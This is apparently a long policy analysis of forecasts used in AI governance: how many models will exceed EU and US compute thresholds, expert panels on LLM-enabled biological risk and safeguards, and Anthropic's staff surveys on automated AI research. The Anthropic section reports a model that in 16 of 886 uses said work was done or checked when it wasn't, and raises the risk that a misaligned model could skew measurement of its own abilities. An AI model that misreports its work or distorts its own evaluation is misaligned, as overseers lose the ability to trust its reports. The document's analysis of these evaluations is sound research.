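The effect of faster growth depends on how far the threshold is below the largest run. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, the largest run this year uses 10^26 FLOP, and developers release ten new models a year in each tenfold band below the largest run. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, next year's will be about 1.6 bands above the threshold, so 16 new models will exceed it. Over four years, starting with this one, the annual counts are 10, 16, 22 and 28, a total of 76. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster growth.

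| Yearly growth of the largest run | Models above 10^25 after four years | Models above 10^26 after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 69 | 29 |
| Fourfold | 76 | 36 |
| Sixfold | 87 | 47 |

Raising the growth rate from threefold to sixfold adds about a quarter to the number of models above 10^25 but more than three-fifths to the number above 10^26. Kumar and Manning's own results follow the same pattern. When they changed the weights so that compute grew about 4.9-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, their median forecast for the end of 2028 rose from 150 to 195 models at the lower threshold and from 64 to 101 at the higher one.

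The number of models in each band matters more. Assuming 20 models per band instead of 10 doubles every figure in the table. That number depends on how many companies can afford to train near the largest scale and how many models each one releases, so the forecast is largely a guess about competition in the industry. Historical data is of little help because the key inputs often have only about six yearly values.

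### Epoch AI's projection and the actual count

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared five weeks after Kumar and Manning's paper. Epoch started from the largest training run instead of the world's total compute. It projected how much a developer would spend on hardware for that run, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release each year and distributed them across different sizes, following the pattern since 2010.

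Epoch's median scenario extends past trends. Its conservative scenario assumes that investment stalls after disappointing progress, and its aggressive one assumes that investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. In the aggressive scenario, the largest computing cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030. Epoch first estimated $2 trillion, but halved it after finding that all the training runs together would need an implausible amount of electricity.

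| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 | 10 | |
| 2027 | 24 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 47 | 80 | |
| 2030 | | 235 | 61 to 528 |

The two forecasts are close for the start of 2027 and then diverge quickly. Because both groups used Epoch's database, any model missing from it was missing from both forecasts, which makes their early agreement less reassuring. Dean, whose growth estimate Kumar and Manning relied on most, also commented on a draft of Epoch's report.

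Epoch used a small pooled forecast to check its assumptions. In March 2025 it asked 13 of its staff how much the largest training run of 2028 would cost and how many models would be near the largest in 2027. Epoch's scenarios roughly matched the average answers. But the staff worked in the same organisation and knew the same data, so their average is a weaker check than the average of 13 independent forecasters would be.

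Epoch also tested its method on past data, more strictly than Kumar and Manning did. Using data only up to 2022, its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of five across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. For comparison, about 20 models passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024. The test used a simplified version of the method that extended the trend in training compute instead of calculating it from investment, so it provides little evidence on whether the investment assumptions are sound.

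The forecasts are hard to check because published counts of the models conflict. In April 2025 Epoch counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. A year later a compliance blog, Tech Jacks Solutions, reported that Epoch had counted 12. The following month, the blog's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave the number as more than 30 and described this as more than a doubling. A running total can't fall from 30 to 12, so the blog's lower figure is either a mistake or a count of something else. "More than 30" is compatible with Epoch's earlier figure but too vague to test a forecast of 77 by the end of 2026.

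The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model, so a regulator and a researcher could get different totals from the same releases. Epoch counts separate training runs, so it doesn't count R1, a further-trained version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, as another model. According to Epoch, EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

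### Models the data miss

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used. For 2023, Epoch's database had 70 notable models that didn't derive from another model, but compute estimates for only 44 of them. Epoch bases its projection on the trend in models with estimates. Epoch argues that this makes little difference by 2030, when the trend for all notable models would give 155 a year instead of 140. That argument depends on the number of models with estimates continuing to grow faster than the total, even though leading developers have tended to publish less.

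The database also leaves out models that few people cite or use. Epoch knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Few of the largest models are missing, because they are expensive and well known. But as the largest training runs move further above 10^25 FLOP each year, models just over that threshold become less likely to qualify as notable. Counts at the EU's threshold should therefore become less complete over time. When Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by giving smaller models a much larger share of compute, their median forecast for the end of 2028 rose from 165 models to 359, with an interval of 205 to 637.

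Newer models don't always use more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, although OpenAI has published no figure for either. Developers can improve an existing model through further training at a fraction of the cost of a new one. Erben and colleagues warn that if this became the main route to better models, compute thresholds would stop working as an early warning, though they saw no sign of this shift when they wrote. One release doesn't establish a trend, but GPT-5 shows why extrapolating the growth of the largest training runs could predict too many models above 10^26 and miss important advances below it.

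Even a developer trying to report its compute accurately can only estimate it. For most language models, compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at each step and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed calculation. A developer can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the proportion of capacity in use. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods' estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

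A twofold difference between compute estimates matters near a threshold. If developers release 15 models a year in each tenfold range of compute, four or five will have used between one and two times the threshold amount. A company could keep such a model out of the category by choosing the method that gives the lower estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing rule includes an independent technical way to check the compute a company reports. Erben and colleagues propose requiring companies to report estimates from both methods, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

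### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A regulator could keep the count from rising by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning give the example of a rule, reset every three months, that covers any new model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the start of the period. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. Across those years, the 90% intervals range from as few as six models to as many as 35. The count stays level because the threshold rises in proportion to the largest run.

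A relative threshold also releases models from the rules even though their abilities haven't changed. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen can still do so after a competitor trains one ten times larger. Erben and colleagues point out that society may adapt, for instance by using other AI models for defence, but not at the same speed for every risk. The choice of threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute abilities or from its lead over all other models.

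Companies could also influence a relative threshold by choosing what to disclose. Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If one company announces a run of 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and smaller models below it are no longer covered, including the company's own. If the company keeps the run secret, its smaller competitors remain covered. Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the general growth trend of the largest models instead, since a single announcement would change the trend less.

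One proposal is to have a permanent body watch the industry and adjust the threshold as needed, with formal reviews twice a year, instead of using an automatic formula. This would cope better with sudden breakthroughs, but developers would find it harder to plan a training run that takes several months. Companies could also time their disclosures to fit the reviews.

### Triggers other than compute

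*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best available way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, partly because outsiders can in principle verify how much was used. Two of the Joint Research Centre's other studies propose criteria that could also catch models whose risk isn't apparent from their compute.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies above a certain size report their monthly users. It argues that a politically or culturally biased model could gradually influence a whole society if enough people rely on it, even if the model is far from the most advanced. The AI Act already provides a basis for considering reach. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it must presume a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business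 users in the EU have access to the model.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes combining tests of general ability with tests for specific harms, such as help with cyberattacks. To limit costs, only models that pass a set level of ability, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would take the more expensive safety tests. Many of the tests are still immature, particularly those for harmful manipulation.

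Neither criterion works before training, but either could add models that the compute forecasts don't count. The AI Office would need to estimate the number of those models separately.

### The 10^26 threshold in the United States

The Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 rule on exports of advanced chips and AI models that aimed to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI. The threshold was just above the compute used to train the largest known models of the time. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released the following month, was the first model to pass it. A threshold at that level made sense for a rule meant to control the next generation of models rather than supervise those already on sale, but Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would have covered dozens of models within three years.

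The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had the authority to adjust the 10^26 threshold. It never needed to, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework. The administration objected to the burden on US companies and the damage to relations with other countries, so the withdrawal is little evidence of whether the threshold was a good choice.

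California's SB 53 uses the same number and requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider, among other things, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them. It can't change the number itself, so the legislature would have to amend the law.

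### Whether a count forecast has changed a threshold

No authority appears to have cited a count forecast when setting a compute threshold. The EU's threshold of 10^25 and the Diffusion Framework's 10^26 both came before the 2025 forecasts. Erben and colleagues think EU legislators probably chose their threshold to match the most advanced models of the time. Epoch thanks an official from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for his input throughout its project, which shows some interest within government. But the UK has no such threshold to apply the results to.

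The closest link between these forecasts and policy is Erben and colleagues' advice to the Commission. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They also forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026, but their estimates run from 25 to 2,007, too wide a range for a regulator to plan staffing around.

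The forecasts may still be enough to support raising the threshold, if the aim is to examine 10 to 20 models. Even the lowest estimate is above that target, and so is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for the end of 2026, which is 51. The forecasts would have to be too high by a factor of more than two to reverse the conclusion. They support the choice of 10^26 less strongly. Kumar and Manning's interval for that threshold at the end of 2026 runs from 12 to 38 models, so the new threshold could meet the target for another year or already catch too many models.

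## Expert forecasts of biological risk and the safeguards on released models

A count of models above a compute threshold helps a regulator plan its workload, but it doesn't measure how much harm any of those models could do. A company needs an estimate of that harm to decide whether to release a model or which safeguards to put on it. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get such an estimate for biological weapons from a panel. The institute later presented a format for pooled forecasts to the EU Code's signatories.

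### The panel and its forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, its summary of the study, reports that 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, while the rest knew one or the other. Most of the experts had a doctorate. They came from places such as leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity.

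The institute invited about 1,500 experts, but only about 3% completed the survey, perhaps because it told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Experts willing to spend that long on questions about AI and bioweapons may be more worried about the subject than their colleagues, which would raise the forecasts.

Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. They first made the estimate with no assumptions about AI. They then repeated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability by early 2026, and for scenarios with safeguards.

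| What the experts assumed | Median probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers to the capability questions. Under the first safeguard, governments would require the most advanced models to be proprietary, so that outsiders couldn't download the weights, and companies would protect them against jailbreaks. Under the second, major economies would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The experts estimated that both together would remove about 90% of the added risk.

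The second scenario has a lower figure than the first, which is odd because a world in which half of all non-experts can make influenza sounds much more dangerous than one in which a model does well on a test. The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of many other abilities, or a quarter of a percentage point may be too small a difference for anyone to judge.

The 95% confidence intervals in the institute's charts indicate how far the median might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. A later survey by the institute gives a better idea of the disagreement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a median of 0.3% among 77 forecasters for a slightly wider event, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of them answered 0.005%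 or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The earlier panel was different, but it probably didn't agree much more closely.

The "fivefold increase" from 0.3% to 1.5% also compares two medians, which may come from different experts. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%. When they assume the new capability, the first raises their forecast to 1.5% and the other two don't change theirs. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three experts think the capability makes no difference. Readers need to see how much each expert's forecast changed to rule this out.

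### Forecasting when a model would match the virologists

The troubleshooting test in the first scenario is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions, most of which include an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer model's results on the text-only questions. It notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

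Most participants predicted that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched a group of top virologists. TIME reported that the forecasters hadn't known about SecureBio's tests, although Seth Donoughe, whose team ran them, was a co-author of the forecasting study. By the following winter, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all outperformed human experts in the experts' own areas of virology.

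TIME reported in a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The experts had put the risk at 1.5% if a model passed the test, up from a baseline of 0.3%, and a model had now passed it. By the experts' own numbers, the headline is correct. For example, an expert might give a model a 5% chance of passing and put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if one does. To arrive at the 0.3% baseline, that expert needs to put the risk at about 0.24% if no model passes, because 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% ≈ 0.3%. Once a model has passed, only the 1.5% estimate applies.

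But someone who expects the test result after 2030 is probably imagining models of the 2030s, which would also be better at many other things. If the test is easier for models than expected, they will reach that result without those other abilities, and 1.5% may be too high. The later survey by Parry and colleagues fits this reading. Its forecasters gave their median of 0.3% some months after o3's result, when experts who had kept to the earlier panel's numbers would have said 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants, so this isn't proof. The institute planned to ask the original experts again, which would show whether they had revised their forecasts as they said they would.

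### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models help people with little training. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

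The main measure was how many people completed three tasks needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were in.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
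| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the result, although each group was small. The second panel greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in the lab, whereas the first had underestimated AI progress, expecting models to take years longer than they did to pass a written test. It would therefore be a mistake to raise the first panel's risk forecasts merely because of that underestimate.

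Five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with the models. With so few successes, the trial couldn't precisely measure the models' effect on the whole sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

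Other measures suggest that the models gave some help. Of the participants with models, 69% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

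The participants could use o3, which had matched top virologists on the written test. The gap may exist partly because experts wrote the test questions, while a novice often doesn't know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Models frequently gave the participants incorrect DNA sequences. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The gap mostly disappears in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level with a model's help.

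### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

Hong and colleagues' result is compatible with the forecast of 1.25%, which was for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models were far from giving non-experts that ability, but it leaves open how dangerous later models are. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with better tools. The participants were also novices who were given a laboratory and materials, whereas a real attacker might have more skill but would have to obtain everything in secret.

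Even if laboratory skill could be measured perfectly, most of the forecast would still depend on judgement. For attacks by individuals and very small groups, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separately estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of them would avoid being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die. In his main scenario, AI helps science and engineering graduates plan an attack and raises the share who could make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1% to 11%, or from 200,000 to 2.2 million of the roughly 20 million graduates in his model.

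The annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% intervals are 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13%, so the lower estimate is at the very bottom of the higher one's interval. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They roughly agree with Righetti and with the institute's panel, which is somewhat reassuring, but the people involved overlap. Righetti was a senior author of the laboratory trial, and the institute helped him run his survey.

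A year without such an epidemic in 2028 would be only weak evidence about which forecast was right. The chance of that is 99.7% if the true risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Even 50 years without one would be unsurprising, with a probability of 86% in the first case and 47% in the second, if the annual risk stayed the same. An epidemic in 2028 would be stronger evidence, though policymakers would prefer to decide before one happens. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right should then give the higher one a probability of about 83%.

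One alternative is to judge forecasters on questions that resolve sooner and give more weight to those who do well. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the risk of an outbreak at a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters and none were virologists. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, describes an earlier tournament in which superforecasters also generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. Weighting people by their short-term record would therefore tend to lower the estimate, but nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting the results of a student's cell cultures are also good at predicting terrorism.

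Another option is to link the forecast to a repeatable experiment. Parry and colleagues sent their forecasters the trial's results, and 65 replied. Twenty-six lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat with newer models in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, they raised their median estimate for an outbreak to 0.7%. They expected the success rate with models in a real repeat to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A trial with current models would test those figures within months, and a result near 25% would give a regulator a pre-agreed reason to revise the risk estimate.

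### Why a conditional forecast doesn't measure a policy's effect

The 0.4% forecast is conditional, meaning that it estimates how likely an epidemic is in a world where the safeguards exist. That world may differ in other ways from one without them, including in the reasons governments adopted the safeguards, so the drop from 1.25% may not all be due to the safeguards. A policymaker needs to know the probability of an epidemic if somebody imposes the safeguards regardless of circumstances. Statisticians write this as P(epidemic | do(safeguards)), to distinguish it from the conditional probability, P(epidemic | safeguards).

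The two can even point in opposite directions. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, 800 have a low risk of an epidemic (0.2% without safeguards) and the other 200 have a high risk (2% without safeguards). Safeguards halve the risk in every case. Governments mostly act when they are alarmed, so they adopt safeguards in 90% of the high-risk futures but only 10% of the low-risk ones.

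| | Low-danger futures | High-danger futures | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 80 | 180 | 0.72% |
| Without safeguards | 720 | 20 | 0.25% |

Adopting safeguards in all 1,000 futures would reduce the average risk of an epidemic from 0.56% to 0.28%. But an accurate forecaster would say that an epidemic is almost three times as likely if governments adopt safeguards. An official who mistook this for the policy's effect would scrap the policy. Prediction markets with conditional contracts have the same problem, because they pay traders for being right about the world in which the condition is met.

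The institute avoided much of this error by asking experts to assume a fixed level of capability, such as half of non-experts being able to make influenza, and then comparing the risk with and without safeguards. In the example, this is like looking only at the high-danger futures, where the comparison correctly gives 2% against 1%. Some distortion can remain. Experts might underestimate the safeguards' effect if they assume that governments would only ban open models after a narrowly averted attack. They might overestimate it if they assume that governments capable of passing such laws would also have better disease surveillance. The question could rule out both assumptions by stating why the safeguards were introduced, such as a court ruling unrelated to biological risk.

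In the capability forecasts, too, the rise in risk from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't all due to the ability being tested, because a model that passes the virology test by early 2026 is also a sign of rapid progress in general. Nor is the rise a measure of the risk added by releasing one particular model. If several competitors' models can already do the same thing, releasing another may add very little, while the first such model with downloadable weights could add a great deal. A company deciding whether to release a model would need forecasts of the risk with and without it.

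### Use by governments and developers

The institute's summary doesn't name a government, regulator or developer that has acted on the forecasts. Later policies are also weak evidence of influence, because the safeguards in the study were already familiar. Before TIME reported the results, it had covered a Claude model that triggered Anthropic's safeguards against biological risk. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* explains that the Biden administration had tied federal research funding to buying synthetic DNA from companies that follow its screening framework. That administration left office while the institute was still collecting answers. Its rule was also weaker than the safeguard in the forecast, since it didn't apply to buyers without federal money. The 0.4% forecast is for a world where all sellers in the major economies are legally required to screen, so a government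 can't claim that reduction for a funding condition.

A citation in a later law or safety report would show that somebody had read the study, but not that it had changed a decision. To show that, officials or developers would have to explain in the document that the forecast led them to choose a stricter safeguard than they otherwise would have.

Righetti's report comes closer to connecting a forecast with a company's own rules. He estimates that his main scenario would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion, and he notes that this would meet the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is his reading of the framework, not a decision by OpenAI, and it depends on his central estimate. His 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. At the same value per death, that range is about $10 billion, a tenth of the framework's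 cut-off, to about $2.5 trillion.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but didn't give them authority over it.

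## Staff surveys as evidence for releasing a model

Most of the people who forecast biological risk had no product to launch, while Anthropic has surveyed its own employees about another danger, AI models that do AI research themselves. In February 2026, the answers of 16 employees were the company's main evidence that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was still below its threshold for this ability.

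Anthropic worries that a model able to automate AI research could speed up the development of its own successors so much that nobody could assess the risks in time. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk, therefore set a threshold for AI research, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then need security against theft of the model, which was already in place, and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals its developers didn't intend.

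Anthropic at first relied on automated tests, since a model that fails at short research tasks can't replace a researcher. Once models began to pass, the tests could no longer rule out that possibility. On one test, Opus 4.6 made a program run 427 times as fast with the help of experimental software, and Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. But a model can pass such a test and still be unable to run a loosely defined project for weeks, so Anthropic turned to people who had worked with the model.

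### Three surveys from November 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic publishes the results of its staff surveys in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards. It has done so since at least September 2025, when the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a staff survey. The table compares three later surveys.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
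|---|---|---|---|
| People asked | 18, mostly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of jobs | 18 |
| Question | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | Is it likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with better tools? | Can it replace an entry-level researcher now, or within three months with better tools? |
| First answers | None said it had crossed the threshold | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible | 1 already, 4 gave it a 50% chance |
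| Follow-up | None reported | The five who said likely or already possible | None |
| Weight in the decision | Added to test results | Main evidence | Less than everyday use |

Only Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 gives a pass mark. The 18 participants, mostly from the company's 30 heaviest users of its coding tool Claude Code, spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half said the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. Two participants called the model a near-complete replacement, with caveats, but none said it had crossed the threshold. The median boost was 100%, or twice the original output, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times. The model would therefore have failed the productivity condition if Anthropic had used the mean.

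For its staff survey on Opus 4.6, Anthropic included people who weren't heavy users, because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Five of the 16 respondents gave positive answers, but some of them contradicted this in other answers, for instance by doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had since become more pessimistic. It then reported the result as 0 of 16.

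This survey had no pass mark. Under the November rule, Opus 4.6 would have passed on the first answers alone, since five of 16 respondents is fewer than half and the median productivity boost was again 100%. The follow-up reduced the five to zero, which mainly changed how the result looked. Anthropic wrote that its decision rested "primarily" on the survey and that the case was more tenuous than for any earlier model.

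In April, Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would again lower the numbers, but it didn't talk to them. By then it had also adopted a new threshold, which a model crossed if it could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Staff answers about whether a model can replace one entry-level colleague are weak evidence on either condition. Anthropic's main stated reason for its decision was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who applies the policy, made this judgement, and the company admitted that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for it.

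### The evidence Anthropic used instead

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, has no section on a staff survey. The decision again rested mainly on everyday use. Anthropic also tracked its models' combined benchmark scores over time and used unpublished measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's outside testing was consistent with the conclusion.

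To support the claim about everyday use, Anthropic described mistakes from 886 uses of a nearly final version. In 41 of them, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. Outsiders can judge such examples more easily than a count of opinions. But Anthropic selected them to illustrate the model's shortcomings, so they don't show how often it did a researcher's job well.

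Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 doesn't cite a staff survey either, but the company's internal measures include "direct productivity estimates", which may well come from employees. Anthropic publishes only part of these measures, for competitive reasons. If staff opinion still counts as evidence, outsiders can see less of it than they could in February.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. An index based on actual work avoids some of the problems of asking 16 people for an opinion, and Anthropic can repeat it every month. But the company used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrates or underrates its own work would distort the result. Anthropic had acknowledged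 a similar problem in February, when its staff used Opus 4.6 under time pressure to debug the software used to test the model. A misaligned model could influence the measurement of its own abilities, but Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own.

The index and the threshold also measure different things. Claude could lead a quarter of the work while the overall pace of progress rises much less, for instance if it mostly leads tasks that weren't limiting progress.

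### What 0 of 16 can show

Suppose the 16 people were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and answered independently. If a share p of all the researchers would say yes, the chance that none of the 16 does is (1 − p)^16. When p is 10%, that chance is about 19%, so the survey could easily miss a minority of that size. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 17%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the share who would say yes. The table applies the same calculation to the other results.

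| Result | Said yes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 18 | 15% |
| Opus 4.6, after the follow-up | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |
| Mythos Preview, including those who said 50% | 5 of 18 | 50% |

The difference between 17% and 55% comes entirely from conversations with five people.

Even the 17% would be a bound on the share of staff who would say yes, not on the probability that the model can replace a researcher. The lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. If Anthropic had asked for percentages, the median would have been 40%, and nobody would have treated that as ruling the ability out.

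The staff surveyed aren't a random sample either. In November, Anthropic recruited mostly from its heaviest users, who know the model best but may do unusual work. In February, it also included people who knew the model less well. Both choices are defensible, but the change makes the two surveys hard to compare. The mean productivity estimate fell from 220% to 152%, even though the newer model was better on most tests. Anthropic attributes the lower figures to the wider sample.

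Colleagues also don't answer independently. They use the same tools, see the same failures and discuss the model with each other before answering. Statisticians often approximate the effective sample size by dividing the number of respondents, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two people's answers. With a correlation of only 0.1, 16 people count as about six independent respondents, and the upper bound rises from 17% to about 37%. At the same correlation, 1,000 employees would count as only about ten.

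A shared blind spot would be worse still, because surveying more colleagues would not reveal it. The February question depended on how much the model could improve with three months of work on its tools. Opus 4.6 had more than doubled its score on the speed test with experimental software, which suggests that people who had used it only with the standard tools might underestimate it.

Anthropic could check the February forecast three months later, unlike the forecasts of an epidemic. The company wrote in June that even the stronger Mythos 5 wasn't close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". This suggests the 11 people who said "unlikely" were right about Opus 4.6, although the wording leaves some doubt about entry-level jobs, and the assessment is again Anthropic's own.

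### The critics' case and the company's reply

Respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and they answer shortly before the planned launch. Their biases differ, since a researcher worried about AI risk might want to warn others and an enthusiast might overrate the model. But in February, only those who answered yes then had to explain their answers to the people running the survey. Anyone who had answered no by mistake had no such chance to change their answer, so the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers.

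The most detailed criticism is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the questionnaire and other unpublished material. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model needed stricter treatment. The key question was under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which may have encouraged people to say no. Based on its earlier trials with software developers, METR also doubts that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work.

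Anthropic told METR that one of the five people contacted again had never directly answered the question. The correct count after the follow-up was therefore 15 people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. Counting that person as a yes raises the upper bound to 26%. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

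METR also objects that Anthropic asked about the wrong event. A model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the research direction would not count as a replacement for a researcher, but it could still speed up progress enormously. The newer threshold partly addresses this because it also covers dramatic acceleration.

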